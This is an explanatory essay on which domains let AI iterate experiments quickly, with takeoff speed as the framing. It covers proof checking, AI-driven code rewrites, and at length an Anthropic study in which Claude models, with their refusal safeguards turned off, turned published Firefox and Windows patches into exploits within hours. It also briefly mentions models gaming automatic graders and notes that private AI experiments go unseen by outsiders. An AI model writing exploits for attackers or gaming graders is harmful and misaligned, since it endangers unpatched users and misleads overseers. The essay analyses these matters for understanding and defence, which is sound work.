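# Which real-world domains let an AI run experiments at machine speed

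## What makes one experiment faster than another

A computer can check some mathematical proofs in milliseconds, while a trial of a new diet takes years. An AI system that learns by trial and error can learn no faster than its trials run, so its rate of progress depends on the field. Six fields cover most of the range of speeds: machine-checked proofs and code, software exploitation, online persuasion, trading, laboratory biology, and research on AI itself.

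The speed of experiments bears on *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. The discussion post *Superintelligence 6* describes how the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by clock time, with a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. For questions about experiments, it is enough to call a takeoff slow if it lasts years or decades and fast if it lasts weeks or months. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, some critics would rather measure takeoff by the work needed to align the systems, that is, to give them the goals their makers intend. Clock time is still the natural unit for experiments, because a ten-day test takes ten days no matter who is waiting for the result.

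In a hypothetical example, a paint company asks an AI to find an outdoor varnish that does not crack. The AI works out a recipe, a technician brushes it onto a wooden panel, and the panel goes into a cabinet that imitates sun and rain. Then the AI studies photographs of the panel and decides what to try next. One full cycle of designing a test, running it, reading the result and choosing the next test is a *round*. In this example, a round takes 30 days, with 20 for thinking and 10 for the cabinet.

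The ten days are the *test latency*, the time from starting a single test to getting its result. The *learning latency* is the time until results are reliable enough to act on. It can be far longer than the test latency when results are noisy, for example because one panel cracked at a knot in the wood. The cabinet may hold fifty panels, and these *parallel tests* add data, but the round still takes ten days. The work has *serial dependence* if the AI cannot design its second recipe before it has seen how the first one failed. The cabinet is a *proxy test*, a faster or cheaper test that stands in for the outcome that matters, here ten years on a garden fence.

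Other properties have less to do with speed. *Reversibility* is whether the experimenter can restore things to how they were before a test, and who bears the burden of doing so. The company can throw away a spoiled panel at its own expense, but a bad varnish on a thousand customers' fences is also a problem for the customers. *Feedback quality* is how clearly and accurately a result shows the experimenter what worked. A cracked panel is poor feedback if the AI changed six ingredients at once. *Outside visibility* is whether third parties can tell that experiments are under way. The resin supplier might guess from the company's orders, but if the AI tried its recipes in a simulation, probably nobody outside the company would know.

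### The round and its ceiling

The time that a project takes follows from these parts:

total time = number of serial rounds × (design time + test time + reading time)

If the varnish needs twelve rounds, the work takes 360 days. An AI that thought infinitely fast would eliminate the 20 days of thinking in each round but not the 10 days in the cabinet, so twelve rounds would take 120 days and the project would be three times as fast. Thinking only ten times faster would achieve most of that gain, because each round would take 12 days and the project would be 2.5 times as fast.

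If thinking takes up a fraction *f* of a project's time, speeding up only the thinking can make the project at most 1/(1 − *f*) times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who presented it in 1967 as a limit on how much extra processors can speed up a program. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science and takes pure mathematics as the favorable case, where perhaps 90% of the bottleneck is intellectual labor, which would allow at most a tenfold speedup. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, so making them a hundred times faster saves less than 5% of the total. Neither figure was measured, but together they show how much the possible speedup depends on *f*, which differs from field to field and which few people have tried to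 measure.

The ceiling also assumes that the number of rounds and the length of a test stay fixed, but better thinking can reduce both. Duraisamy concedes that the proportions could shift once AI passes some threshold of ability. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes several ways to save time. An experimenter may find the answer in old data and skip the test, swap a slow test for an equally reliable fast one, or combine several questions in one test and untangle the results afterwards. If the varnish AI needed four rounds where a human team would need twelve, the 120 days would shrink to 40 and the speedup would be ninefold. The *bottleneck argument* holds that takeoff will be slow because progress must wait for real-world experiments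 or other scarce inputs, and much of the dispute over it is about how far better thinking can reduce the time spent on experiments.

Failed ideas increase the number of rounds needed. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) reports that only a third of the ideas tested on Microsoft's experimentation platform improved the measure they targeted, and that the share was lower in products already refined through earlier tests, such as the search engine Bing.

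### When running more tests at once helps

An experimenter who cannot shorten a test can try to run many at once. Whether that reduces the number of rounds depends on the problem. Theorists have worked out some cases where it greatly reduces them and others where it barely helps.

Choosing from a fixed list of options takes few rounds. Statisticians study this as the *multi-armed bandit*, after the slot machine: each arm pays out at random, at a rate the player doesn't know, and the player tries to find the good arms without wasting many pulls on bad ones. The model dates from 1933 and was developed with medical trials in mind. Looking at every result before choosing the next pull can take too long in practice. *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (Tuynman and Degenne, 2025) describes an alternative in which the player makes many pulls in one batch and sees the results only when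 the batch ends. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) reports that on the order of log log *T* batches, where *T* is the total number of pulls, are enough for the best possible guarantee against worst-case losses. With natural logarithms, log log *T* is about 1.9 for a thousand pulls and 2.6 for a million. A paint company with fifty recipes already on paper is in roughly this position and can fill the cabinet and be nearly finished after a few rounds.

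Searching for a recipe that nobody has written down can be much slower. *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (Balkanski and Singer, 2018) studies the search for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of *n* variables. An algorithm works in sequential rounds and may ask a huge number of questions in each (any polynomial in *n*), but no question may depend on the answer to another in the same round. On the worst functions of this kind, the algorithm approaches the lowest point no faster than one that asks a single question per round, as long as the number of rounds stays well below the cube root of *n*. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the error takes about four times as many rounds.

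The proof builds functions whose lowest point is described in blocks, with one more block than there are rounds. A question asked too early almost certainly gets an answer that does not depend on the later blocks, so each round can uncover only the next block, and the last one is still hidden when the rounds run out. Balkanski and Singer acknowledge that Arkadi Nemirovski proved a similar result in 1994. Their result concerns the worst case, and they note that parallel questions do help when the function is a sum of many separate parts or has few variables. For one well-known problem of choosing a good subset from *n* items, new methods from 2018 cut the number of rounds from about *n* to about the logarithm of *n*. Some serial dependence therefore comes from the methods people currently know and can disappear when someone finds a better one.

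Practical research mixes the two situations. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) imagines a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, build and test each improvement, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would change that by letting them test many ideas in parallel. Trammell applies the same reasoning to computing, where more hardware allows more experiments at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips make a single experiment faster.

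### Why a fast test can teach slowly

Test latency on a web page is very short, because a visitor clicks a button or leaves it alone within moments. But one visitor's choice is almost no evidence of whether a round button works better than a square one, because people click or don't for many other reasons. The experimenter has to show each version to many people and compare the averages.

How many people? Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, offered a rule of thumb for comparing two options:

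*n* ≈ 16 *s*² / *d*²

Here *n* is the number of subjects in each group, *s*² is the variance (how widely individual outcomes scatter) and *d* is the difference the experimenter wants to detect. The 16 comes from two conventional settings, 80% power and a two-sided significance level of 5%. Power of 80% means that if the true difference is *d*, the experiment has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result. The 5% level means that if there is no difference, chance alone will still produce a significant result 5% of the time. With 90% power and a 1% level, the 16 becomes 30.

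Suppose a drug helps 45% of patients and a placebo helps 35%. The average is 40%, so the variance for a yes-or-no outcome is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The difference is 0.10, which squared is 0.01, so the rule gives 16 × 0.24 / 0.01 = 384 patients in each group. Because the difference is squared, detecting one half as large takes about four times as many patients.

In online experiments, the differences to be detected are usually tiny. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to a page where 7.19% of visitors clicked. Detecting a relative improvement of 2%, from 7.19% to about 7.33%, requires 516,325 users in each group. A site with 10,000 new visitors a day would need more than three months to fill both groups.

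That page came from a published study in which 919 visits had seemed to show that rounded shapes raised clicks by 55%. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three commercial websites, with roughly two to three million users each, and found improvements of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none statistically distinguishable from zero. One test ran for 42 days and the other two for 112. The small study was quicker, but it was almost certainly wrong. If the true effect were 2%, the small study would have had about a 3% chance of detecting an improvement, and any significant improvement it reported would have been, on average, about 28 times too large. Larger tests can also mislead. Where only one idea in ten works, the median across several organizations that test at scale, 22% of significant results are false alarms even at 80% power. An AI that acted on every significant result would then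 base about one in five of its follow-up rounds on a false alarm.

More traffic helps with noise, so a site with a million visitors a day can collect enough data in about a day, but it doesn't shorten delays. Kohavi and Longbotham advise running a test for at least a week to cover a full weekly cycle, and longer if users may be reacting to the novelty of a change. Purchases are noisier than clicks, so measuring them takes larger samples. From 25 large field experiments on advertising, Lewis and Rao (2015) concluded that an informative experiment can easily require more than 10 million person-weeks, for instance a million people over ten weeks.

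### Verifier's law

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, folded much of this into one claim. *Verifier's law* holds that the ease of training an AI to solve a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei names five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
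3. Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the check tracks the real quality of a solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

The second condition is that each test finishes quickly, and the third is that tests can run in parallel. The other three describe feedback quality. Wei's reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, gets a score for each and adjusts itself to score higher. Quick, clean scores allow many adjustments, each based on a lot of information. Wei thinks this speed of iteration is why progress has been faster in the digital world than in the physical one. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that in effect guesses and checks. One of its problems, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven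 unit hexagons, meets all five conditions.

As evidence, Wei cites AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Virtually all the popular ones of the past decade met the first four conditions, and AI has solved most of them. But he says that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. The record therefore includes few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison, so it is better evidence that AI masters tasks it can check than that it fails at other tasks. "Proportional" is imprecise too, since nobody has a scale for verifiability. People can also make a task easier to verify by writing an answer key or a thorough set of software tests, which takes effort once and makes every later check quick.

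The list omits reversibility. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, came closer to including it. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted, he wrote that an AI's practice environment has to be efficient, rewardable and *resettable*, so that a new attempt can begin. A hexagon puzzle can be reset without effort, but restoring a customer's lost trust in a brand of varnish takes work.

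Wei's conditions also leave out whether outsiders can see the task, because they concern only what helps the learner. An AI can learn equally well from two equally verifiable tasks when one leaves traces throughout other people's systems and the other runs unseen on a private computer, but outsiders have a chance to object only to the first.

Some outcomes take months or years to appear. Wei notes that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Under his law, such a task is hard to train on. In practice people use a proxy test, and the task can then seem to meet all five conditions while the AI learns the wrong thing. Kohavi and Longbotham give an example from search engines. A company may want market share in the long run, but share of queries is a misleading short-term measure, because a worse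 search engine makes people type more queries before they find an answer. They recommend counting how often each user comes back, though this takes more users to measure with the same precision.

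## Proofs and programs that a computer can check

In mathematics and programming, a test can be a computation, so it doesn't have to wait for anything to happen in the outside world, and the answer often arrives within seconds. These fields come closest to meeting Wei's conditions for a task that AI learns easily.

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. An author writes a theorem as a formal statement, followed by a proof. A small program called the *kernel* then confirms that each step follows, by fixed rules, from definitions, axioms or earlier theorems. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even, the author writes the numbers as 2*a* and 2*b* and their sum as 2(*a* + *b*), and the kernel accepts the proof. If the author wrote 2*ab* by mistake, Lean would reject the proof and point to the faulty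 step, and the author, human or AI, could try again. An author can postpone a step by writing the word *sorry* in its place, which makes gaps easy to find. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* examines ten proofs released by the AI company OpenAI and finds no *sorry* in the main files and no axioms beyond the three standard ones.

Ordinary software has *test suites*, collections of small programs that each run part of the software on a chosen input and compare the output with the expected answer. A test for a calendar might ask for the day after 28 February 2028 and expect 29 February. A suite covers only the inputs that someone thought of. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that programmers can use tools like Lean to prove that code always meets its specification, even in odd cases that nobody thought to test. But a suite reports how many tests failed, so an AI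 can tell whether it is getting closer, while Lean's kernel only accepts or rejects a proof.

A failed attempt is a file, and deleting it undoes the attempt. An AI can also make many attempts at once on separate copies. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding solutions to ten open problems at roughly $2,000 in total, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. That figure excludes the work of the people who then turned the arguments into manuscripts.

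### Results from 2026

In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and the new proof covers every dimension. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day. OpenAI relied on specialists, including a Nobel laureate, to check a physics result it announced at the same time, and they were still reviewing it. The public learned of the proof more than a week after the model found it, because work of this kind runs on private computers where outsiders can't see it.

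Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a multi-year community effort to translate it into Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI model, completed a Lean proof in 11 days, working largely on its own. Claude wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Splitting a proof into intermediate theorems lets people or programs work in parallel, because one can look for the proof of a stated theorem while others assume it and carry on.

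Proofs about software once took so much work that few people attempted them. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. Anthropic and its partner Theorem report in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Comparing the two projects' times would not measure a speedup, because they proved different things. The seL4 proof covers the program's full behavior, while one of the new proofs shows that test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

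The largest published example of the test-suite loop is a rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. Its makers had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand, and their mistakes kept causing crashes. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how AI agents took 11 days to move all 535,496 lines to Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. An *AI agent* is a model that uses software tools to act over many steps without a person directing each step. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, while other copies searched the new code for faults.

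None of that code worked at first, so the agents ran the tests, fixed what failed and ran them again. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23, and a day and a half later every test passed on Linux. The servers ran 135 builds in roughly the last week, or about twenty a day. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so his estimate of the human time deserves some caution.

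Agents working in parallel on one copy of the code began to disrupt each other's work within about two minutes. The disk had no room to give each agent its own copy, so Sumner settled on four copies with sixteen agents each. Some tests took more than a minute, and others used so many resources that the machine crashed several times.

Willison (2026) considers the test suite crucial to the rewrite. Bun's developers had written the suite in TypeScript rather than Zig, so the same tests could check both the old program and the new one.

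More generally, rebuilding a program suits AI because the original already defines what the copy should do. An AI can run both on as many generated inputs as it needs and treat any difference in output as a failure, so nobody has to write down the right answers. Even if the source code is missing, the AI can compile its best guess and compare the result with the original file byte by byte. However, these comparisons also treat the original's mistakes as correct. Sumner's port copied an old indexing error from the Zig code, and a changed setting later caused that error to crash the program.

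### What a passing check leaves open

The kernel checks a proof only against its formal statement. As noze points out, a person still has to read that statement and judge whether it means the same as the original conjecture. If the person misses a difference, the kernel won't detect it, and the result is a true theorem that doesn't settle the conjecture.

Sometimes the checked theorem is narrower than the paper's claims. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes six OpenAI papers about spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted the proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but the papers also state that there are infinitely many. Other results have no Lean version. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists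 188 papers from an October release, and OpenAI warns that some of the results without a Lean version "could have issues."

A verified program also depends on software that the proof doesn't cover. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes tested a verified version of the compression library zlib with automatically generated inputs and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the program runs on.

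Test suites miss more errors than proof checkers do. The new Bun passed every test but still had 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and no longer did. One came from a line of code that ran in the developer version but that the compiler removed from the user version. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) reports a similar pattern in statistical programming. Compared with chatbots, agents eliminated almost all the loud failures, in which a script crashes or omits results, but only about half of the silent ones, in which it runs and returns a wrong number. An agent can see a crash and try again, but it has no way to detect a wrong number unless someone already knows the right one.

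### Where people slow the work down

A correct proof is of limited use to mathematicians who can't follow it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that he found the central idea of one OpenAI proof deep inside the paper, introduced without comment, and that the Lean version "doesn't give me any understanding." Software also has to pass through further stages before full release. Sumner merged the new version of Bun into the main code on 14 May, but after 11 rounds of security review it was still available only as a preview on 8 July.

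Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured this loss of speed across more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared how their activity changed. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The number of projects rose by 50%, but releases rose by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew but their total use did not. The apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which.

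Comparing 180% with 30% somewhat overstates the gap. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that, by design, agents that work alone cannot release software, so the study has no release estimate for them. It is better to compare the 30% with the 140%, which still leaves a large gap.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work at each stage. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between what one stage produces and the human effort at the next, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. With human effort fixed and, for illustration, equal weight on both inputs, the standard formula gives

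output = 1 / ∛(½ + ½ / *x*³)

where *x* is the amount arriving from the stage before, and *x* and output both start at 1. Doubling *x* raises output by 21%. Increasing *x* without limit raises it by only 26%. As with Amdahl's law, the stage that has not become faster sets a ceiling.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked them to double their output of *pull requests*, proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before they are added to the program. Ten months later, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months, and estimated that AI multiplied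 output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase happened among all developers at the same time, so the researchers cannot tell how much of it AI caused.

Human review at the company did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Yet the share of changes that developers had to reverse did not rise. That is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the researchers note that many defects don't lead to a reversal and that reversals are a poor measure of how hard the code will be to maintain.

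*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) generalizes this pattern. In its model, the cost of automating work falls exponentially as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while the cost of verifying it still depends on human time and experience. Human checking then becomes the scarce resource. The supply of checkers may even shrink, because AI takes over the junior work that teaches people to judge results.

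One obvious answer is to automate the checking too. Kleppmann expects AI to bring software proofs into ordinary programming, and so does Galois, a company that specializes in such proofs, in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*. If an AI writes a bad proof, the checker rejects it and nobody has to read it. According to Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Catalini and his co-authors call using AI to check AI a "tempting shortcut", since two systems that share the same assumptions can reinforce the same errors. This is a serious objection to AI reviewers, such as the copies of Claude that inspected the Bun code, but it applies much less to a proof checker, whose fixed rules do not depend on what the AI assumed. Someone still has to choose the right statement to prove, though, and for most software nobody has written down exactly what the program should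 do.

People can also skip the checking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI code from 224 organizations. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, though this gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor. In the most heavily automated group, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Human review therefore limits the pace only where people choose to wait for it, whereas the varnish panel's ten days in the cabinet can't be skipped.

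## Finding and exploiting software flaws

Every large program contains mistakes, and some of them let outsiders do things the owner never meant to allow, such as reading other people's files. Security specialists call these mistakes *vulnerabilities*, or flaws. A *patch* is a change to the program that removes a flaw, and an *exploit* is code that takes advantage of one.

Suppose a company sells a program for booking dental appointments, and a flaw in it lets any patient read every other patient's records. Once the company learns of the flaw, it publishes a patch, which each dental practice then has to install. One practice installs it the same night, while another waits a month for its computer technician to visit. The *patch gap* is the time between a patch's publication and its installation, so here it ranges from a few hours to a month. During that time the flaw is public knowledge, and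 anyone with an exploit can still read the waiting practice's records.

A *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers used before a patch existed, so defenders had zero days to prepare. An *n-day* is a flaw whose patch was published *n* days ago.

Writing an exploit is much like ordinary programming. The attacker can install the booking program on a private computer, try something, see whether it worked and restore the computer to its earlier state, often within minutes and with nobody watching. This work fits Wei's conditions for a task that AI learns easily. An attack on a real dental practice is harder to rehearse. The practice's computers may differ from the attacker's copy, each attempt can leave a trace that somebody notices, and the practice can't take back records once someone has copied them.

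### From patch to exploit in hours

Writing exploits for published flaws used to be slow work for a few experts, and the delay protected people who were slow to install patches. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives examples. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the patch, and a public exploit for the 2023 flaw Citrix Bleed took about two weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit.

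Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much AI shortens this delay. They gave several Claude models published patches and timed how long the models took to produce exploits. For the test, they turned off the safeguards that make Anthropic's public models refuse such work.

Eighteen of the patches were for the part of the Firefox web browser that runs programs inside web pages. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, shipped them in the versions released on 24 February and 24 March 2026. Six models each got three tries at each patch, on an isolated computer without internet access. A try ended when the model signaled that it was done or had used three million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

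A model first had to crash the unpatched program by triggering the flaw, which proved that it had found the flaw and understood what set it off. Then it had to turn the crash into a working exploit. A grading program accepted a result only if it worked on the unpatched version and failed on the patched one.

Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, produced a crash for 14 of the 18 flaws. The first crash took about 12 minutes, 13 were ready within 40 minutes, and the last came after about three hours. The model then wrote working exploits for eight of the flaws in roughly 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic sells to the public, produced 11 crashes and two exploits, while the older Opus 4.5 produced two crashes and no exploits.

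Three tries are too few to tell skill from luck, so the researchers repeated the crash test 50 times for each flaw with the three best models. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven of the flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so on only one.

The other 21 patches came from Microsoft Windows, which is harder because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code. The researchers chose flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system, from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ends. Each lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. Mythos Preview produced a crash for 18 of the 21 within six hours, the first in 31 minutes, at a total cost of about $2,200. It wrote full exploits for eight flaws for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*, the slowest of the eight took about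 5.7 hours. None of the other models completed one, although Opus 4.8 came close several times.

With each patch, Microsoft publishes a forecast of how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw. It had rated 14 of the 21 flaws "less likely" or "unlikely." Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of those 14, and a full exploit for one flaw rated "unlikely." The ratings may need revising because Microsoft based them on what human researchers can do.

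These times assume all the attempts run at once. For each flaw, the researchers took the fastest successful try and then sorted the flaws by time, so "eight exploits in 12 hours" appears to mean that the slowest of the eight took 12 hours. Parallel tests work very well here because the flaws are unrelated, so a model can start on one without waiting for the result of another. An attacker with more money could cover more patches in the same 12 hours. Work on a single flaw is more sequential, since the crash has to come before the exploit, and extra copies would shorten it only if one got lucky.

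### What the test left out

Because Mozilla develops Firefox in public, a fix appears in its source code before the updated browser comes out. The median wait for the patches in the test was 19 days, so the earliest exploit would have been ready 18 days before users could install the fix. Firefox is also one of the better cases for defenders, since it downloads updates automatically and needs only a restart. On Windows, Microsoft's Autopatch service sends updates to an organization's machines in stages. It typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of them, and it forces a restart on day 11. All eight Windows exploits would have been ready before the evening of the first day.

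The researchers reconstructed this race using only Firefox fixes that had been public for at least 90 days, and no model attacked anybody's browser. Xiao and colleagues point out that an attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, none of which they measured. They tested one component of Firefox on its own, although real browser attacks usually chain several exploits. The Windows flaws are useful only to an attacker who already has an account on the machine. An outside customer would also run into the safeguards that the researchers had turned off.

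The model got better feedback than an attacker could expect in a real attack. The researchers had set up the Windows machines to show immediately when an attempt triggered the flaw, and scripts sent the model the result of each attempt. Because a model may find a way to satisfy an automatic grader without doing the task, the researchers had a separate AI read the code of each Windows exploit and run it again on a fresh machine.

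No human experts worked on the same patches under the same conditions, so the speedup is unknown. WannaCry's 59 days are a poor baseline because they include everything the attackers did between the patch and the attack, and perhaps weeks of inactivity. The test does show that, for some flaws, the step that once needed rare expertise now takes hours and costs about as much as a laptop.

### How long machines stay unpatched

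Organizations often have good reasons to delay a patch. They test it first to make sure it won't crash their systems, and many patches require them to take a system offline.

Qualys, which sells software for tracking flaws, contributed more than a billion repair records to Verizon's annual breach report for 2026. The records cover flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as having been used by attackers. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) counts each flaw on each machine as a separate case. In 2025, 35% of cases were still unrepaired 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. About 9%, or 47 million cases, had no near-term prospect of repair.

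Defenders took a median of nine days to close a case after detecting it, about as long as before, but the number of cases had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Verizon's analysts suggest that the records may show a maximum speed, or "speed of light", for any process that depends on people to set priorities, approve changes and schedule downtime. Qualys has a commercial interest in this interpretation because it sells automated repair as the solution.

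Phones can take longer still, because a fix has to pass through several organizations. *Aftershock* (2026) studied flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of Google's Android system. It found that fixes reached Google's own Pixel phones a median of 181 days after the original fix, and about 150 days after the flaw was made public.

When the patch gap lasts weeks or months, it makes little difference whether an exploit takes one hour or twelve, and defenders gain more by shortening the gap. Mozilla has moved from monthly to roughly weekly small updates, and CISA now recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws within three days (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). Three days is still six times as long as Mythos Preview needed for its eight Firefox exploits.

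### Why published times to exploit disagree

If AI has already made real attacks faster, the time between a flaw's publication and its first use should be falling. Several organizations publish a "time to exploit" figure, but the figures range from minus seven days to several months.

The negative figures come from Google and Mandiant. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives an average time to exploit of 63 days for 2018, minus one day for 2024 and an estimated minus seven days for 2025. The average includes both n-days and zero-days, with zero-days counted as negative times.

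An invented example shows how this works. Suppose attackers used seven flaws 16 days before the patch came out and another three flaws 14 days after it. The average is

(7 × (−16) + 3 × 14) / 10 = −7 days

although the attackers took two weeks for every flaw that already had a patch. If they gave up on those three flaws altogether, the average would fall to minus 16 days without anyone having worked faster.

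Zero-days also made up most of the real data, accounting for 97 of the 138 exploited flaws from 2023 that Mandiant studied. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* puts the average time to exploitation that year at five days, down from 32 in the previous two years, and attributes the drop partly to a larger share of zero-days and partly to faster use of n-days. The average does not separate the two causes, and only the faster use of n-days corresponds to what Anthropic tested. It also excludes the time attackers spend searching for unknown flaws.

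The choice of cases also matters, because Mandiant's report covers its investigations of targeted attacks, whose victims are more likely than most to face attackers with zero-days. The three flaws Mandiant encountered most often in 2025 were all zero-days.

VulnCheck, another security company, measured the time from a flaw's appearance in the public catalog of known flaws to the earliest evidence of an attack. The median was 80 days for the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. The 2026 sample consists of all 495 flaws for which such evidence first emerged in those six months. It includes older flaws that attackers had only just begun to use, which raise the median. Yet attackers had used 23% of the flaws on or before the day of publication, so no single number describes both these immediate attacks and the many very late ones.

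*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites a study by Householder and colleagues of 3,164 flaws for which someone had published exploit code. The median time until publication was two days, but the mean was 91 days because the code for some flaws appeared very late. Publishing exploit code is different from using it to attack someone. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) treats published exploits as a measure of the supply of attack tools and observed attacks as a measure of their use, and by that division Anthropic's test concerns supply.

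The true date of the first attack is unknown for many flaws, because investigators rarely publish the day, or give only the month or quarter, and because unnoticed attacks are missing from the data. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* describes an earlier study that searched the records of 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. These attacks had lasted 312 days on average. After the flaws became public, attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000, which fits the idea that many more attackers can use a flaw once they know about it.

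### Has AI changed the attacks yet?

Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with the exploitation of a flaw, more than began with stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years. It also says that attackers are using AI to shrink the time defenders have "from months to mere hours." The announcement gives no measurement for that claim, and the data come from 2025, before the release of the models that did best in Anthropic's test.

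Mandiant's figure for 2025 is nearly the same, with 32% of intrusions beginning with an exploit, but Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that attackers had begun to use AI for parts of their work, but that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from human and organizational failures.

The data for 2026 are mixed. In the first half of the year, attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, close to the counts for 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). Over the same six months, the number of newly published flaws rose by 45% from the previous half-year, while the number known to be exploited rose by only 10%. Rapid7 (2026), a competitor of VulnCheck, found a sharper change a year earlier, counting 146 newly disclosed high-severity flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from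 71 in 2024. The two companies count different sets of flaws, so their figures don't contradict each other, but someone could cite only the figures that support their view.

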